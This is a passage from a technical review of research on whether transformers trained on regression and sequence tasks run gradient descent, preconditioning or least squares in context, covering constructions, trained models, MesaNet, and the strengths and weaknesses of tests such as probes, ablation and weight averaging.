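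In *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) instead used random rotations to study 30-layer softmax models that solve linear systems with 15 unknowns. They reduced each layer to two numbers, one for the scores and one for the values. They then put the simplified matrices back into the network and ran it on new tasks with the same rotations. The squared correlation with the original predictions was above 0.98, and the mean squared error changed by 0.0064 (the labels have variance 1). Unlike the layer-by-layer average for EAGLE, this test directly measures how the simplification affects the network's predictions.

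The models lowered the median condition number of the system from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer. A layer usually improved it when its two numbers had opposite signs and the number for the values had an absolute value below 1. The researchers used this pattern to develop RAPID, an algorithm that improves the conditioning of symmetric positive definite matrices. Each step first mixes the coordinates at random. For each row, it then finds the smallest off-diagonal entry and adds a small multiple of the row with that index. Finally, it makes the same change to the columns.

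*A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* identifies which parts of its algorithm were learned. The trained attention suggested the sign of the correction and the use of the same transformation on both sides. The experimenters introduced the random mixing through an intervention during training. They also chose to replace the softmax with a single entry per row, use a fast transform for the mixing, and set the step size by a formula.

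In tests without any trained network, 500 steps of RAPID reduced condition numbers of about 10,000 to between 5 and 6 for four families of synthetic matrices. It also improved the conditioning of all 31 matrices from practical applications at every tested number of steps. But for a matrix with 1,024 rows, 500 steps require more than ten times as much arithmetic as solving the system directly by Cholesky factorisation. The researchers leave a full comparison of running times to future work. RAPID is more plausibly a new algorithm than EAGLE is, but more of it comes from its designers.

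## What does a model trained on next-step prediction compute?

Most of the experiments so far used prompts of labelled pairs and scored one answer at the end. Language models instead learn to predict every item in a plain sequence from the items before it. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) asks whether this kind of training also leads to gradient-based learning inside the network. The paper calls such an algorithm a mesa-optimizer, a term from Hubinger and colleagues (2019) for a learned optimizer that runs in a model's forward pass.

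In the main task, each sequence follows the rule s_(t+1) = W s_t plus noise. W is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Each sequence has its own W, so the network has to estimate W from the items it has seen so far. Each item has 10 entries, and a sequence usually has 50 items. The training loss is the sum of the squared errors at all positions. A causal mask limits the sum G for token t to tokens 1 to t, so a layer works on a separate regression problem at every position.

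### One gradient step at every position

The regression pairs are now neighbouring items: s_1 is an input with label s_2, and s_2 is an input with label s_3. To put each pair in one token, the construction uses three slots,

e_t = (Φ_0 s_t, s_t, s_(t−1)),

which hold an initial prediction of the next item, the current item and the previous item. Φ_0 is the starting estimate of W. The weights are

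Q = [0 0 0; 0 0 0; 0 I 0], P = [0 ηI −ηΦ_0; 0 0 0; 0 0 0].

Q compares the current item of the receiving token with the previous item of each attended token, so the score is s_(j−1)^T s_t. P writes η times the error of the starting estimate on the attended pair into the first slot. The head therefore adds

η Σ_j (s_j − Φ_0 s_(j−1)) s_(j−1)^T s_t,

which changes the prediction as one gradient step would, using the summed squared error on all pairs up to time t.

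For example, let W rotate vectors by 90 degrees, so the sequence is (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1), (1, 0) and so on. Set Φ_0 = 0 and η = 1. At the third item, only the first pair has a nonzero score, −1, so the layer predicts −(0, 1) = (0, −1), which is correct. At the fifth item, the first and third pairs have scores 1 and −1, so the layer predicts (0, 1) − (0, −1) = (0, 2), twice the right answer. The sum grows with the number of pairs while η stays the same, so the trained η is a compromise between early and late positions.

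### Why stacking the step goes wrong

With a query at the end and no causal mask, the first layer corrects all labels with the same estimate of w, and the second layer can continue from that estimate. With a causal mask, the first layer corrects each token using only the pairs up to that token's position. The second layer then adds up errors from many older estimates instead of from the current one.

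For example, suppose there are four labelled pairs with input 1 and label 2, and each step adds 0.2 times the summed errors to an estimate of w that starts at 0. Ordinary gradient descent reaches 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 after one step and 1.6 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 1.92 after two, close to the right value of 2. Under a causal mask, the estimates at the four tokens after the first layer are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. Their errors are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 4, so the second layer moves the last estimate to 1.6 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4. Von Oswald and colleagues call the stacked algorithm biased and, citing an analysis by Ding and colleagues (2023), expect it to be slower than ordinary gradient descent. GD++ has the same problem, because its layers also change each input using only the data before it.

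### First an inverse, then one step

The alternative is to leave the earlier items unchanged and transform only the current one. Let S_t be the second-moment matrix, the sum of s_j s_j^T over all items before s_t. Ridge regression with penalty r predicts

(Σ_(j<t) s_(j+1) s_j^T) (S_t + r I)^-1 s_t.

This is one gradient step from zero with η = 1, applied to the preconditioned input (S_t + r I)^-1 s_t instead of s_t. In the rotation example, S_5 is twice the identity, so with a negligible penalty r the preconditioned input is half the fifth item, and the prediction changes from (0, 2) to the correct (0, 1).

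The layers approximate the preconditioned input step by step. They start from z = s_t and repeat

z ← z + α (s_t − (S_t + r I) z),

which numerical analysts call Richardson iteration. Along a direction where S_t + r I has the eigenvalue 2, an entry of 1 becomes 0.6, 0.52 and 0.504 with α = 0.4, approaching 0.5. Von Oswald and colleagues also allow a momentum term, which turns the method into Chebyshev iteration and speeds up convergence. A final layer then takes the gradient step.

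Only the product S_t z requires attention. The layer computes it from the previous-item slots, which never change, so the mask does not interfere. The remaining terms are scaled copies of vectors in the same token. The proof assumes they are easy to add, but linear attention alone adds only cubic terms, so it cannot copy these vectors exactly.

A token with four slots avoids this problem. Let it hold a prediction p, a working copy z of the current item, and unchanged copies of s_t and s_(t−1). One head can make both of the updates

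p ← p + η Σ_j s_j s_(j−1)^T z and z ← z − η S_t z.

If p starts at 0 and z starts at s_t, k such layers give the same prediction as k ordinary gradient steps on all pairs up to t. With the four pairs above and a query of 1, p is 1.6 after one layer and 1.92 after two, as in gradient descent without a mask.

### Trained linear models

For the linear models, von Oswald and colleagues supplied ready-made tokens (0, s_t, s_(t−1)). They clipped activations to between −4 and 4 to stabilise training.

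The trained one-layer model had the blocks of the construction, and its loss matched that of one gradient step at every sequence length. The researchers had to fit both the learning rate and the starting estimate Φ_0 to match its outputs perfectly. Averaging the trained products with the constructed ones barely changed the loss. The weights also contained some faint additional entries, which the researchers attribute to a modified objective, although the formula they print for it is the ordinary one.

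In the six-layer model, P and Q consisted of blocks close to multiples of the identity. Replacing each relevant block with the identity times the mean of its diagonal reduced the 3,200 entries of P and Q in each head to 16 numbers, and the resulting network had nearly the same loss as the trained one. Averaging the trained and simplified weights also barely changed the loss.

This test shows that the 16 numbers are sufficient. The earlier symmetry argument already predicts the block structure, because rotating all items doesn't change the distribution of sequences, so the algorithm has to be inferred from the values of the numbers. The researchers found the compressed formula too convoluted to connect exactly with their construction.

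They therefore used probes, simple linear models that predict a chosen quantity from a layer's activations. One set of probes predicted the next item and another predicted the preconditioned input. Both became more accurate with each layer and with longer contexts. In the construction, the prediction appears only in the final step, so they concluded that the trained model runs a hybrid that improves the prediction and the conditioning at the same time. The four-slot scheme above also improves the prediction in every layer. The appendix showing the six-layer weights lists a token with four slots, (0, s_t, s_t, s_(t−1)), although the main text gives three.

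The researchers also compared the model's error with that of six steps of their construction. The two error curves nearly coincided, even though the researchers had tuned the construction for the lowest error rather than for agreement with the model. This makes the match more convincing, but other efficient solvers could have a similar error.

In a control experiment, every sequence used the same W, so the network could store W in its weights instead of estimating it. A single layer then did far better than one gradient step, its weights had less structure, and the probes for the preconditioned input were less accurate and barely improved with depth. The earlier probe results therefore depend on the task and would not appear in just any trained network.

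Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, got a less favourable result for deep linear models. They trained models with one to six layers on noiseless sequences of five-dimensional items, with layer normalisation. With few layers, the models were competitive with gradient descent, but beyond three layers, the same number of well-tuned gradient steps gave an error orders of magnitude lower. Sander and colleagues note that their theory covers only one layer. Another possible reason is that their tokens had three slots, too few to hold a working copy of the current item alongside the unchanged one.

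### Softmax models bind neighbouring items

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained standard transformers with seven softmax attention layers, multi-layer perceptrons and layer normalisation. Each token now held only the current item, so the model had to combine neighbouring items itself, which the researchers call token binding.

A linear probe on the first layer's output at position 50 recovered item 49 almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for older items. Consistent with this, attention maps averaged over 2,048 sequences show that the first layer attended almost only to the current position and the one before it.

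How many items the first layer combines depends on the task. In one version, the model received 5 numbers per step from a system with 15 hidden variables. Without noise, the next observation is a linear function of the last k observations if 5k is at least 15, so the model needs at least three observations. Probes recovered the previous four with low error. In another version, the sequences followed a nonlinear rule, and probes could recover the features that rule uses from the early perceptron layers.

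The later layers behaved much like linear attention. The researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs. As they increased the input dimension up to 60, replacing any layer except the first affected the loss less and less. This fits the earlier alternating-token experiment, where training succeeded only with a softmax in the first layer.

The probes for the next item and for the preconditioned input also improved with depth in these models. Their error closely followed that of the construction with one step per attention layer. This evidence is less direct than the evidence for linear models, because the researchers did not reduce the softmax weights to a short formula.

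Token binding also explains a mistake that models trained on sequences make when given ordinary regression prompts of the form x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2 and so on. A model that binds all neighbours also treats y_1 as an input with label x_2, so n true pairs come with n − 1 false ones. The models' error on these prompts rose briefly and then fell, and least squares fitted to the same mixture of true and false pairs showed the same initial rise. The error dropped considerably when the researchers inserted a trained separator token between the pairs.

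### When training provably finds the gradient step

The theorems on this question use a simpler task without noise. W is diagonal, and its entries are complex numbers of absolute value 1, so each step changes the phase of every coordinate but not its size. Sander and colleagues start every sequence with a vector of ones, require the blocks of P and Q to be multiples of the identity, and prove that the best such layer takes one gradient step from zero. For long training sequences of up to T items, the step size is about 3/(2T). The part of the prediction that points towards the right answer is then about 1.5 times its correct size at the last position and about the correct size two thirds of the way through, which is the compromise described above.

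This theorem describes the minimum of the loss but doesn't establish whether training reaches it. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies gradient flow for a layer that divides its sums by the number of pairs. Training starts with only the two blocks of the construction nonzero, each a multiple of the identity. If the coordinates of the first item are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, gradient flow converges to a layer that computes one gradient step from zero. The symmetry of the data keeps the gradient at zero for all other entries.

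But the learned step can predict badly. Since the size of each coordinate never changes, a longer sequence provides no new information about the typical size of the inputs. In long sequences, the layer predicts c x² times the right answer for a coordinate that starts at x, where c is the learned step size. Training minimises the average of x² (1 − c x²)², which gives

c = E[x⁴]/E[x⁶].

For a normal distribution with variance σ², c = 3σ⁴/(15σ⁶) = 1/(5σ²). The average of c x² is 1/5, so the predictions are on average a fifth of the right size, however long the sequences are. In the earlier regression task, each prompt contains many independent inputs, so the average of their squares approaches the true variance and the predictions are no longer too small.

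Zheng and colleagues give an exact condition for the learned step to succeed. In one distribution that satisfies it, the first item of each sequence has a single nonzero entry, either c_0 or −c_0. Every relevant x² then equals c_0², so one step size is right for all sequences. This is a very easy case because each sequence has only one active coordinate.

They also show that the result for sequences starting with a vector of ones depends on the restriction to diagonal blocks. Blocking the gradients of the off-diagonal entries makes training converge to the gradient step. Otherwise, those entries have nonzero gradients at the gradient-step solution, so training cannot end there. In simulations, training ended at dense matrices with strong diagonals, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a form of preconditioned gradient descent. In simulations with Gaussian first items, training from small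 random weights led to the expected diagonal structure, but the diagonal values differed.

With plain tokens, the best algorithm can differ from gradient descent. Sander and colleagues gave one layer without a residual connection the tokens e_t = s_t and learned weights for each position, and restricted P and Q to diagonal matrices in every head. With at least as many heads as coordinates, the layer predicts perfectly from the last two items. Coordinate by coordinate, it multiplies the last item by the complex conjugate of the one before to get the diagonal of W. It then multiplies this by the last item. If one coordinate of W is i, for example, the sequence 1, i, −1 gives −1 × (−i) = i, and the next item is i × (−1) = −i.

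If the entries of W come in conjugate pairs, each pair describes a real rotation R_θ by some angle θ, and half as many heads suffice. The layer can then use the identity 2 cos θ R_θ − I = R_2θ to predict two steps ahead from the second-to-last item. These solutions work because the data are noiseless and a single pair of consecutive items determines W. With noisy items or a dense W, a model has to combine many such pairs, which makes least squares more useful.

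### A layer that solves least squares exactly

Von Oswald and colleagues also designed an attention layer that computes directly what their construction approximates over many layers. The mesa-layer treats the keys k_j as inputs and the values v_j as targets. At every position, it finds the matrix Φ that minimises

½ Σ_j ‖v_j − Φ k_j‖² + (r/2) ‖Φ‖²

over the tokens so far, and it applies Φ to the current query q_t. Training sets the penalty r along with the other weights. The solution is

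Φ = (Σ_j v_j k_j^T) R_t, with R_t = (Σ_j k_j k_j^T + r I)^-1.

For a very large r, R_t is close to I/r and the layer reduces to linear attention, apart from scale. To avoid inverting a matrix at every token, the layer updates the previous inverse with the Sherman-Morrison formula:

R_t = R_(t−1) − R_(t−1) k_t k_t^T R_(t−1) / (1 + k_t^T R_(t−1) k_t).

With the toy examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) from the first section and r = 1, R falls from 1 to 1/2 and then to 1/6. For the query 4, the layer outputs 15 × 1/6 × 4 = 10, which is the ridge prediction.

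On the fully observed linear task, one mesa-layer had a lower loss than six layers of linear attention. With plain tokens, the best model on all three kinds of sequence had only two attention layers: a softmax layer for token binding and a mesa-layer. Standard transformers approach this model's loss as they become deeper, which the researchers consider further evidence for mesa-optimization. But least squares on suitable features is close to the best possible method for these sequences, so any sufficiently good model would approach the same loss.

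The update formula processes one token at a time, which makes training slow on parallel hardware, and it becomes numerically unstable if the layer gradually forgets old tokens. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with the conjugate gradient method, which can run for many positions in parallel and allows forgetting. With zero iterations, the layer is gated linear attention. Running k iterations takes roughly k times as much arithmetic, but the layer can stop earlier on tokens whose equations are easy to solve.

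MesaNets with 140, 440 and 940 million parameters, trained on text, predicted held-out text better overall than recurrent models of the same size, such as Mamba2 and DeltaNet, and better than a transformer with the same base architecture. But their advantage over the transformer came from tokens early in the sequence, and the transformer predicted later tokens better. The performance of all the recurrent models, including MesaNet, dropped sharply on benchmarks that require information from a long context.

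These results show that exact least squares is a useful component, but they don't show that standard transformers already compute it, since a new layer may help by doing something the old one doesn't. In the 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues tested mesa-layers in small language models, where the layers did better than linear attention and came close to softmax. They wrote that this was not enough to establish mesa-optimization in standard transformers and called for more reverse engineering. The results on late tokens also fit poorly with the idea that softmax transformers mainly approximate least squares, since an exact solver should do best when it has the most examples. But those results could also arise because MesaNet compresses the whole context into matrices of fixed size, while a transformer keeps every token.

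## How is a claimed algorithm checked?

A test supports the claim that a network runs a certain algorithm only if a network running a different algorithm would fail it. The table lists the usual tests, roughly from weakest to strongest, each with a mistaken account that could still pass it.

| Test | A mistaken account that could still pass |
|---|---|
| Equal loss | Any other method with the same average error |
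| Equal predictions | Another method that gives the same answers on these prompts |
| Equal sensitivity to the query | Another way of computing the same estimate of w |
| Agreement outside the training range | Another method that reacts to the change in the same way |
| Agreement after every layer | An account that omits part of what one layer passes to the next |
| Probes | An account built on a quantity that is present but unused |
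| Ablation and intervention | An account that mistakes a side effect of the change for the component's role |
| Replacing the trained weights | Weights that do the same task without everything the trained ones do |
| Averaging trained and proposed weights | Weights that differ only where the loss is insensitive |

The order of these tests is approximate because they all depend on the prompts. For example, replacing the weights and then measuring only the training loss is little better than comparing losses.

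### Equal losses and equal predictions

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) compares a transformer's error on noiseless regression with the errors of several simple methods. One is least squares, the best possible estimator for this task, so its error is a lower bound for every other method. Another estimates w by the average of y_j x_j, which is one gradient step from zero with η = 1. A network that reaches the lower bound has solved the task, but its loss doesn't show which algorithm it uses.

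When two models have equal losses close to the minimum possible, matching predictions are almost no further evidence that they run the same algorithm. A model's mean squared error exceeds the minimum by the mean squared difference between its predictions and the best possible ones. If two models each exceed the minimum by ε, the mean squared difference between their predictions is at most 4ε, whatever algorithms they run.

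The problem gets worse when there is plenty of clean data. The next table shows the share of w that each method misses in its worst direction, assuming noiseless labels, 10-dimensional standard normal inputs, and eigenvalues of S_xx in the Marchenko-Pastur range. The gradient steps use the best fixed size h, and Newton's iteration starts from Z = hI, as in the earlier comparison with GD++.

| Method | 20 examples | 1,000 examples |
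|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0% | 0% |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | 37% | 0.1% |
| 5 gradient steps | 74% | 0.03% |
| 3 Newton iterations | 62% | 0.0002% |

With 1,000 examples in the prompt, a network that matches one of these methods matches all of them, so a useful comparison needs short prompts, noisy labels or inputs with very unequal variances.

### The closest of several candidates

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, used such prompts to compare full softmax transformers with textbook methods. Their main model had 16 layers and was trained on prompts with 40 examples and 8-dimensional inputs. They measured the squared difference between the transformer's predictions and each method's, and the squared distance between their implied weight vectors. They estimated the transformer's implied weights by fitting a linear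 model to its predictions on additional inputs.

On noiseless data, the squared difference between the network's predictions and those of least squares stayed below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Nearest neighbours, one gradient step and one pass of stochastic gradient descent matched the network's predictions less closely. The most informative prompts had fewer than eight examples, so many weight vectors fitted them perfectly. The network's predictions agreed with those of the shortest such vector, which least squares selects by convention.

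The researchers then added label noise of variance σ² and drew w with variance τ². At every noise level, the ridge penalty that best matched the network was σ²/τ², which gives the lowest expected error. This rules out ordinary least squares for the noisy case. But training minimises the distance to ridge regression with this penalty, so any algorithm that approximates it accurately would pass this test.

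When Akyürek and colleagues varied the depth, one-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was poor in absolute terms. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more were closest to least squares. The researchers call these regimes algorithmic phases. The candidate algorithms did not include several gradient steps on the whole prompt. Gradient descent stopped early shrinks the estimate most in directions with small eigenvalues, much as ridge regression does, so the models with two to four layers could be running an unfinished iterative solver.

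A model's size also gives evidence about which algorithm it uses. Akyürek and colleagues constructed a transformer that performs ridge regression one example at a time with the Sherman-Morrison formula. This construction has to store a d × d matrix in a token. Trained models came close to ridge regression with only 16 numbers per token for d = 8 and 32 for d = 16. Even a symmetric 8 × 8 matrix has 36 independent entries, so the smallest models are unlikely to use this construction as written.

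### Sensitivity to the query

Von Oswald and colleagues used three measures of similarity, averaged over 10,000 new tasks:

- the distance between the two models' predictions
- the cosine of the angle between their sensitivities, where a sensitivity is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the query input
- the distance between their sensitivities

A linear transformer that masks the query out of G predicts u^T x_q, so its sensitivity is u, its estimate of w. If two models have the same u for a prompt, they make the same prediction for every query that follows those examples. The cosine alone doesn't establish this because it ignores length. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine of 1, but the second gives predictions twice as large.

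A cosine should also be compared with a baseline. For 10 examples with 10-dimensional uniform inputs, as in most of the experiments, the estimate after one gradient step has a cosine of about 0.71 with the true w, which least squares would recover exactly. This figure is calculated from the moments of the inputs. With 100 examples, the cosine between the two methods' estimates would be about 0.95, even though the methods are very different. High values are therefore weak evidence on long prompts.

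The cosine between the trained one-layer model and the constructed gradient step was practically 1. In the looped two-layer and the five-layer models, the cosine with plain gradient descent was still visibly below 1 at the end of training, while the cosine with tuned GD++ came very close to 1. This rules out plain gradient descent for the deeper models, but another procedure could still produce the same u as GD++.

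### Inputs outside the training range

Von Oswald and colleagues then changed the test data, either by drawing inputs between −α and α (α = 1 in training) or by multiplying w by α.

Changing the input range distinguishes gradient descent from least squares. At α = 2, the squared error of one gradient step tuned for α = 1 is about five times that of always predicting zero, while least squares is still exact. As described earlier, the trained layer's loss rose with that of the gradient step. This is good evidence for gradient descent, because a layer that solved the task well would have produced a different curve.

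Multiplying w by α is a much weaker test. Least squares, gradient descent and GD++ are all linear in the labels, so their squared errors scale by a factor of α². A match rules out only methods that adjust to the size of the labels, such as the noise-dependent shrinkage described earlier.

In a third test, the researchers drew inputs from a normal, exponential or Laplace distribution, chosen at random. The looped models still behaved almost exactly like GD++, while deeper models with separate weights again matched it less closely on very large inputs.

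### Layer by layer, and the dispute over Newton's method

Comparing the network with the proposed algorithm after every layer tests the intermediate steps as well as the final output. Lutz and colleagues did this for EAGLE, though their average gave little weight to the final output.

A comparison of this kind led to a dispute over softmax transformers. Fu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* that these models approximate Newton's iteration rather than gradient descent. They report that predictions from successive layers match those from successive Newton iterations, with each middle layer corresponding to about three iterations. Gradient descent needs exponentially more steps to match each additional layer.

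The predictions by themselves cannot separate the two methods. If Newton's iteration starts from Z = hI, k iterations multiply the error along each direction by

(1 − hλ)^(2^k).

This is also the error after 2^k gradient steps of size h, and the two estimates are identical on every prompt. The argument for Newton's method therefore depends on speed. With three Newton iterations per layer, the equivalent number of gradient steps grows eightfold with each layer, and an algorithm that takes a fixed number of plain gradient steps per layer cannot match that growth.

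Fast convergence is evidence against plain gradient descent, but it doesn't single out Newton's method either. Vladymyrov and colleagues later proved that GD++ also converges at a second-order rate, although it takes an ordinary gradient step in each layer and never stores an approximate inverse. To decide between GD++ and Newton's method, researchers would have to find the transformed inputs of GD++ or the matrix Z of Newton's iteration inside the network and show that later layers use them.

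### What a probe can establish

Akyürek and colleagues looked for two intermediate quantities in a model trained on four-dimensional inputs. These were S_xy (the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels) and the least-squares estimate of w. They trained a separate probe for each quantity and each number of examples. Each probe learned which token positions to read and passed their activations to either a linear map or a small two-layer network.

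The probes could recover S_xy at around layer 7 and w at around layer 12, which is the order in which a solver would compute them. The two-layer probes were more accurate than the linear ones, so the model stores both quantities in a nonlinear form, unlike the researchers' constructions. As a control, the researchers trained another transformer on tasks where w was always a vector of ones, so it did not need to learn from the prompt. Probes recovered S_xy much less accurately from this control model. The researchers describe the results as preliminary.

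A successful probe can be misleading because a flexible probe may do part of the computation itself. If the activations contained S_xx and S_xy, a large enough probe could solve for w even if the model never did.

A probe could also appear to find w in a model that had computed only S_xy, because the two are closely related. For 40 examples with four-dimensional standard normal inputs, S_xy/n alone explains about 89% of the variance of w. In this experiment, w appears later than S_xy, which suggests that the model does something more after computing S_xy.

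Finally, the model may not use the quantity at all. A one-layer linear transformer shows this exactly. Take the weights for one gradient step and set the input-to-input block of P to the identity instead of zero. The query's input slot then holds

(I + S_xx) x_q,

and a linear probe could read this transformed input perfectly. It looks like the input transformation in GD++, but no later layer reads it, and the prediction is still that of one gradient step. The same caution applies to the probes for previous items in models trained on sequences.

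### Changing activations and weights

Researchers can test whether a network uses a quantity by changing that quantity and observing the output. The simplest version is ablation, which removes a component or sets it to a fixed value.

In the worked example for GD++, with eigenvalues between 0.1 and 1, two layers leave a worst-case error of 53%. Setting c to zero in the first layer and changing nothing else raises this to 222%, because the second layer's step size of 3.7 was right for a largest eigenvalue of 0.44, and that eigenvalue now stays at 1. Two well-tuned plain gradient steps would leave only 67%. The ablation correctly shows that the second layer depends on the transformed inputs, but most of the increase in error comes from a step size that no longer fits.

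Activation patching is a more targeted check that replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that patching a chosen direction can seem to locate a feature where the model doesn't represent it in the way the experiment suggests.

For example, suppose two prompts produce the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the first coordinate affects nothing later and the second controls the output. If we replace the first activation's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the second activation's, we get (0, −1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now −1, a value that neither prompt produces. Someone who saw only the change in output could conclude that the diagonal carries the feature. In a linear transformer without an embedding, researchers can instead change the input or label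 slot, whose meaning they know.

Looking at single components can mislead in a similar way. Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods*, studied transformers that process nested brackets. They showed that many different solutions work, including some in which the attention pattern of one layer is almost random. A linear transformer with two heads gives a simple example of the same problem. Let both heads have the P of one gradient step, and write I_x for the matrix with the identity in its input block and zeros elsewhere. If the first head has an arbitrary matrix R as its Q and the second has I_x − R, their contributions add up to

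P G R + P G (I_x − R) = P G I_x.

Together the heads take a plain gradient step, but neither Q would suggest it.

### Replacing and averaging the weights

If the proposed algorithm comes with explicit weights, researchers can test it by putting those weights into the network. The six-layer sequence model described above still worked when 16 numbers per head replaced its trained matrices. This kind of test shows that the proposed weights are sufficient for the task. To show that they also do what the trained weights did, researchers have to compare the two networks' outputs on the same prompts, including prompts outside the training range.

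One check is to average the trained and proposed weights and test whether the resulting network also works. Von Oswald and colleagues adapted this check from research showing that separately trained networks can be approximately equivalent once their neurons are reordered. A linear transformer needs a correction for scale instead of a reordering.

Suppose one model has P = Q = 1 and another has P = 4 and Q = 1/4. Both compute the same function because the product PQ is 1 in each. Averaging their weights gives P = 2.5 and Q = 0.625, so the product is about 1.56 and every update is about 56% too large. If the second model had P = Q = −1 instead, the averaged weights would be zero and the layer would do nothing. If mismatched scales also explain why averaging failed for five separate layers, that failure is not strong evidence against GD++.

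Averaging two models' weights can also leave the loss unchanged even when the weights differ. For example, two one-layer models could differ in all 121 entries that don't affect the prediction. Comparing the polynomial's coefficients avoids this problem for a single layer.

### Feeding the output back

An algorithm that runs over many steps also has to pass a correct state from each step to the next. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (Roy and Karmakar, 2026) shows why this needs a separate test. The task is to find a directed acyclic graph of causes and effects. A standard solver repeatedly improves a matrix W of edge strengths, while a multiplier α controls how strongly it penalises cycles. The next update depends on both W and α, so a network that reproduced only W would not have the full state.

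Roy and Karmakar hand-coded the weights for one update, using linear attention and additional feed-forward layers. They first gave the network and the solver identical states. Across 254 cases, the largest relative difference between the two was 3 × 10^-15 for W and about 10^-13 for α, both at the level of rounding error.

They then passed the network's full output directly through three blocks. An earlier version of their code failed this test, with errors of up to 0.00014 in W and 0.1 in α, because it left intermediate results in coordinates that the next block used in its own calculations. Clearing those coordinates reduced the errors to the level of rounding error. The single-update test had not revealed the fault because it encoded every input from scratch.

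Small errors can also grow without any fault of this kind. If each update adds an error of at most ε and multiplies existing errors by at most κ, the total after L updates is at most

ε (1 + κ + κ² + ... + κ^(L−1)).

For 12 updates, this is less than 2ε if κ = 0.5, 12ε if κ = 1, and about 257ε if κ = 1.5. The solver does not correct errors in α near a graph without cycles, so κ is at least 1 there.

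Roy and Karmakar also trained ordinary attention models to imitate the update on graphs with five variables. On their scale for single updates, a model that copies its input scores about 1. With the smaller training set, linear and softmax attention scored almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.94. After 12 updates with the output fed back, the mean error was 24 for linear attention and 0.64 for softmax, compared with 0.86 for copying. The standard error for linear attention was almost as large as its mean because a few of the linear models had diverged.

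With about ten times more data, the softmax model's error fell to 0.67 for a single update and 0.40 after 12 updates. On graphs with 10 variables, however, its error for a single update was 1.56, worse than copying. These models had fewer layers than the construction and lacked some of its operations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a suitable network could learn the constructed algorithm.

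The accuracy of the final graph would have been a poor test of whether a model runs the claimed algorithm, because a model that runs it correctly also reproduces its errors. When Roy and Karmakar replayed the construction's arithmetic on 220 datasets, it returned exactly the same graphs as the solver, including the wrong edges. On a benchmark network called ALARM, both made about 32 edge errors on average, while another solver made about 21.

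### A sceptical reading of the evidence

*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a post by Blaine, who runs AI Safety Tokyo, makes several objections to drawing conclusions about real transformers from these tests. Blaine accepts that a trained one-layer linear model takes a gradient step, and considers the cosine between sensitivities the most important evidence because equal losses and predictions are only suggestive.

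One objection is that the one-layer result is nearly inevitable because a linear transformer amounts to a single matrix multiplication. This is true for the query but not for the whole prompt, because the matrix that multiplies the query depends on the examples through G, and no fixed matrix could do the same. The optimality theorems do support a weaker version of the objection, since they show that a single layer has little to learn besides a gradient step.

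Blaine also points out that the deeper models do not match gradient descent, and suspects that GD++ fits because it has additional parameters to adjust. This suspicion is hard to defend for the looped models, where GD++ has two adjustable numbers and, in a three-layer model, the trained P visibly contains the additional diagonal that GD++ requires. The objection is stronger for five separate layers, where GD++ has 10 adjustable numbers.

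GD++ appears with two layers but not with one because transforming the inputs helps only if a later layer uses them.

For models with softmax attention or perceptrons, the cosine similarity gets close to 1 without reaching it. Blaine concludes that the models cannot be the same, which is correct if "the same" means exactly equal. But trained weights never match a construction exactly, so a fairer test is whether the remaining difference is smaller than the difference between the competing algorithms.

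The post also criticizes the baseline used by Dai and colleagues (2022). They compared the effect of examples in a prompt with that of fine-tuning a language model on the same examples, and found that the two effects resembled each other more than they resembled random changes. Blaine replies that any two changes that improve a model may be more similar to each other than to noise. A better baseline would be a change that improves the model as much by some other means.

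A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Gradient descent in activation space* noted that GD++ closely resembles the usual dynamics of gradient descent on linear regression. The formulas given earlier support this, since GD++ changes the inputs the same way a gradient step changes the error in w.

Showing that a model's layers gradually revise a prediction would require the same probe to work at every layer. The tuned lens instead trains a separate linear probe to predict the next token from each layer of a language model. Later probes are more accurate, and another reader suggested this as evidence that language models improve a prediction step by step. Blaine answered that any layered network would show this pattern, because later layers have more useful features. An image classifier that detects lines, then eyes, then faces would show it too. Probes do transfer between layers of a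 language model with a small loss of accuracy, but the loss tends to grow with the distance between the layers. In a linear transformer with joined tokens, the label slot meets the same-probe requirement, since Vladymyrov and colleagues could read a prediction from it after every layer without training a probe.

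## Do the findings hold for softmax attention and language models?

The evidence for the gradient interpretation is strongest in small softmax models trained directly on regression or classification, and much weaker in language models trained on text. Language models contain several parts that linear transformers lack, and each part invalidates a different step of the weight analysis.

| Part of a language model | Step that no longer works |
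|---|---|
| Softmax | Summarising the whole prompt in one matrix G |
| Multi-layer perceptrons | Following a token through the layers with attention matrices alone |
| Layer normalisation | Reading an entry of P as a fixed step size |
| Learned embeddings | Giving each row and column of P and Q a meaning |
| Discrete text | Deriving the best weights from a known distribution of tasks |

An analyst can still compute Q and P for a softmax head, because the scores depend only on Q and the written values only on P. But the exponentials and the division mean that the head's output can't be regrouped exactly into P G Q e_i. The regrouping still holds approximately when all scores are small. For example, scores of 0.1 and −0.1 give softmax weights of 0.55 and 0.45, which are equal weights plus a correction proportional to the scores. The approximation fails for scores of 3 and −3, which give weights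 of 0.998 and 0.002.

Layer normalisation rescales each token separately, so the same entry of P can have a large effect on one prompt and a small one on another. For ordinary text, researchers also lack both the symmetries and the known best estimator that the optimality proofs for regression use, so they can't calculate which weights should be zero.

### A softmax layer as a gradient step

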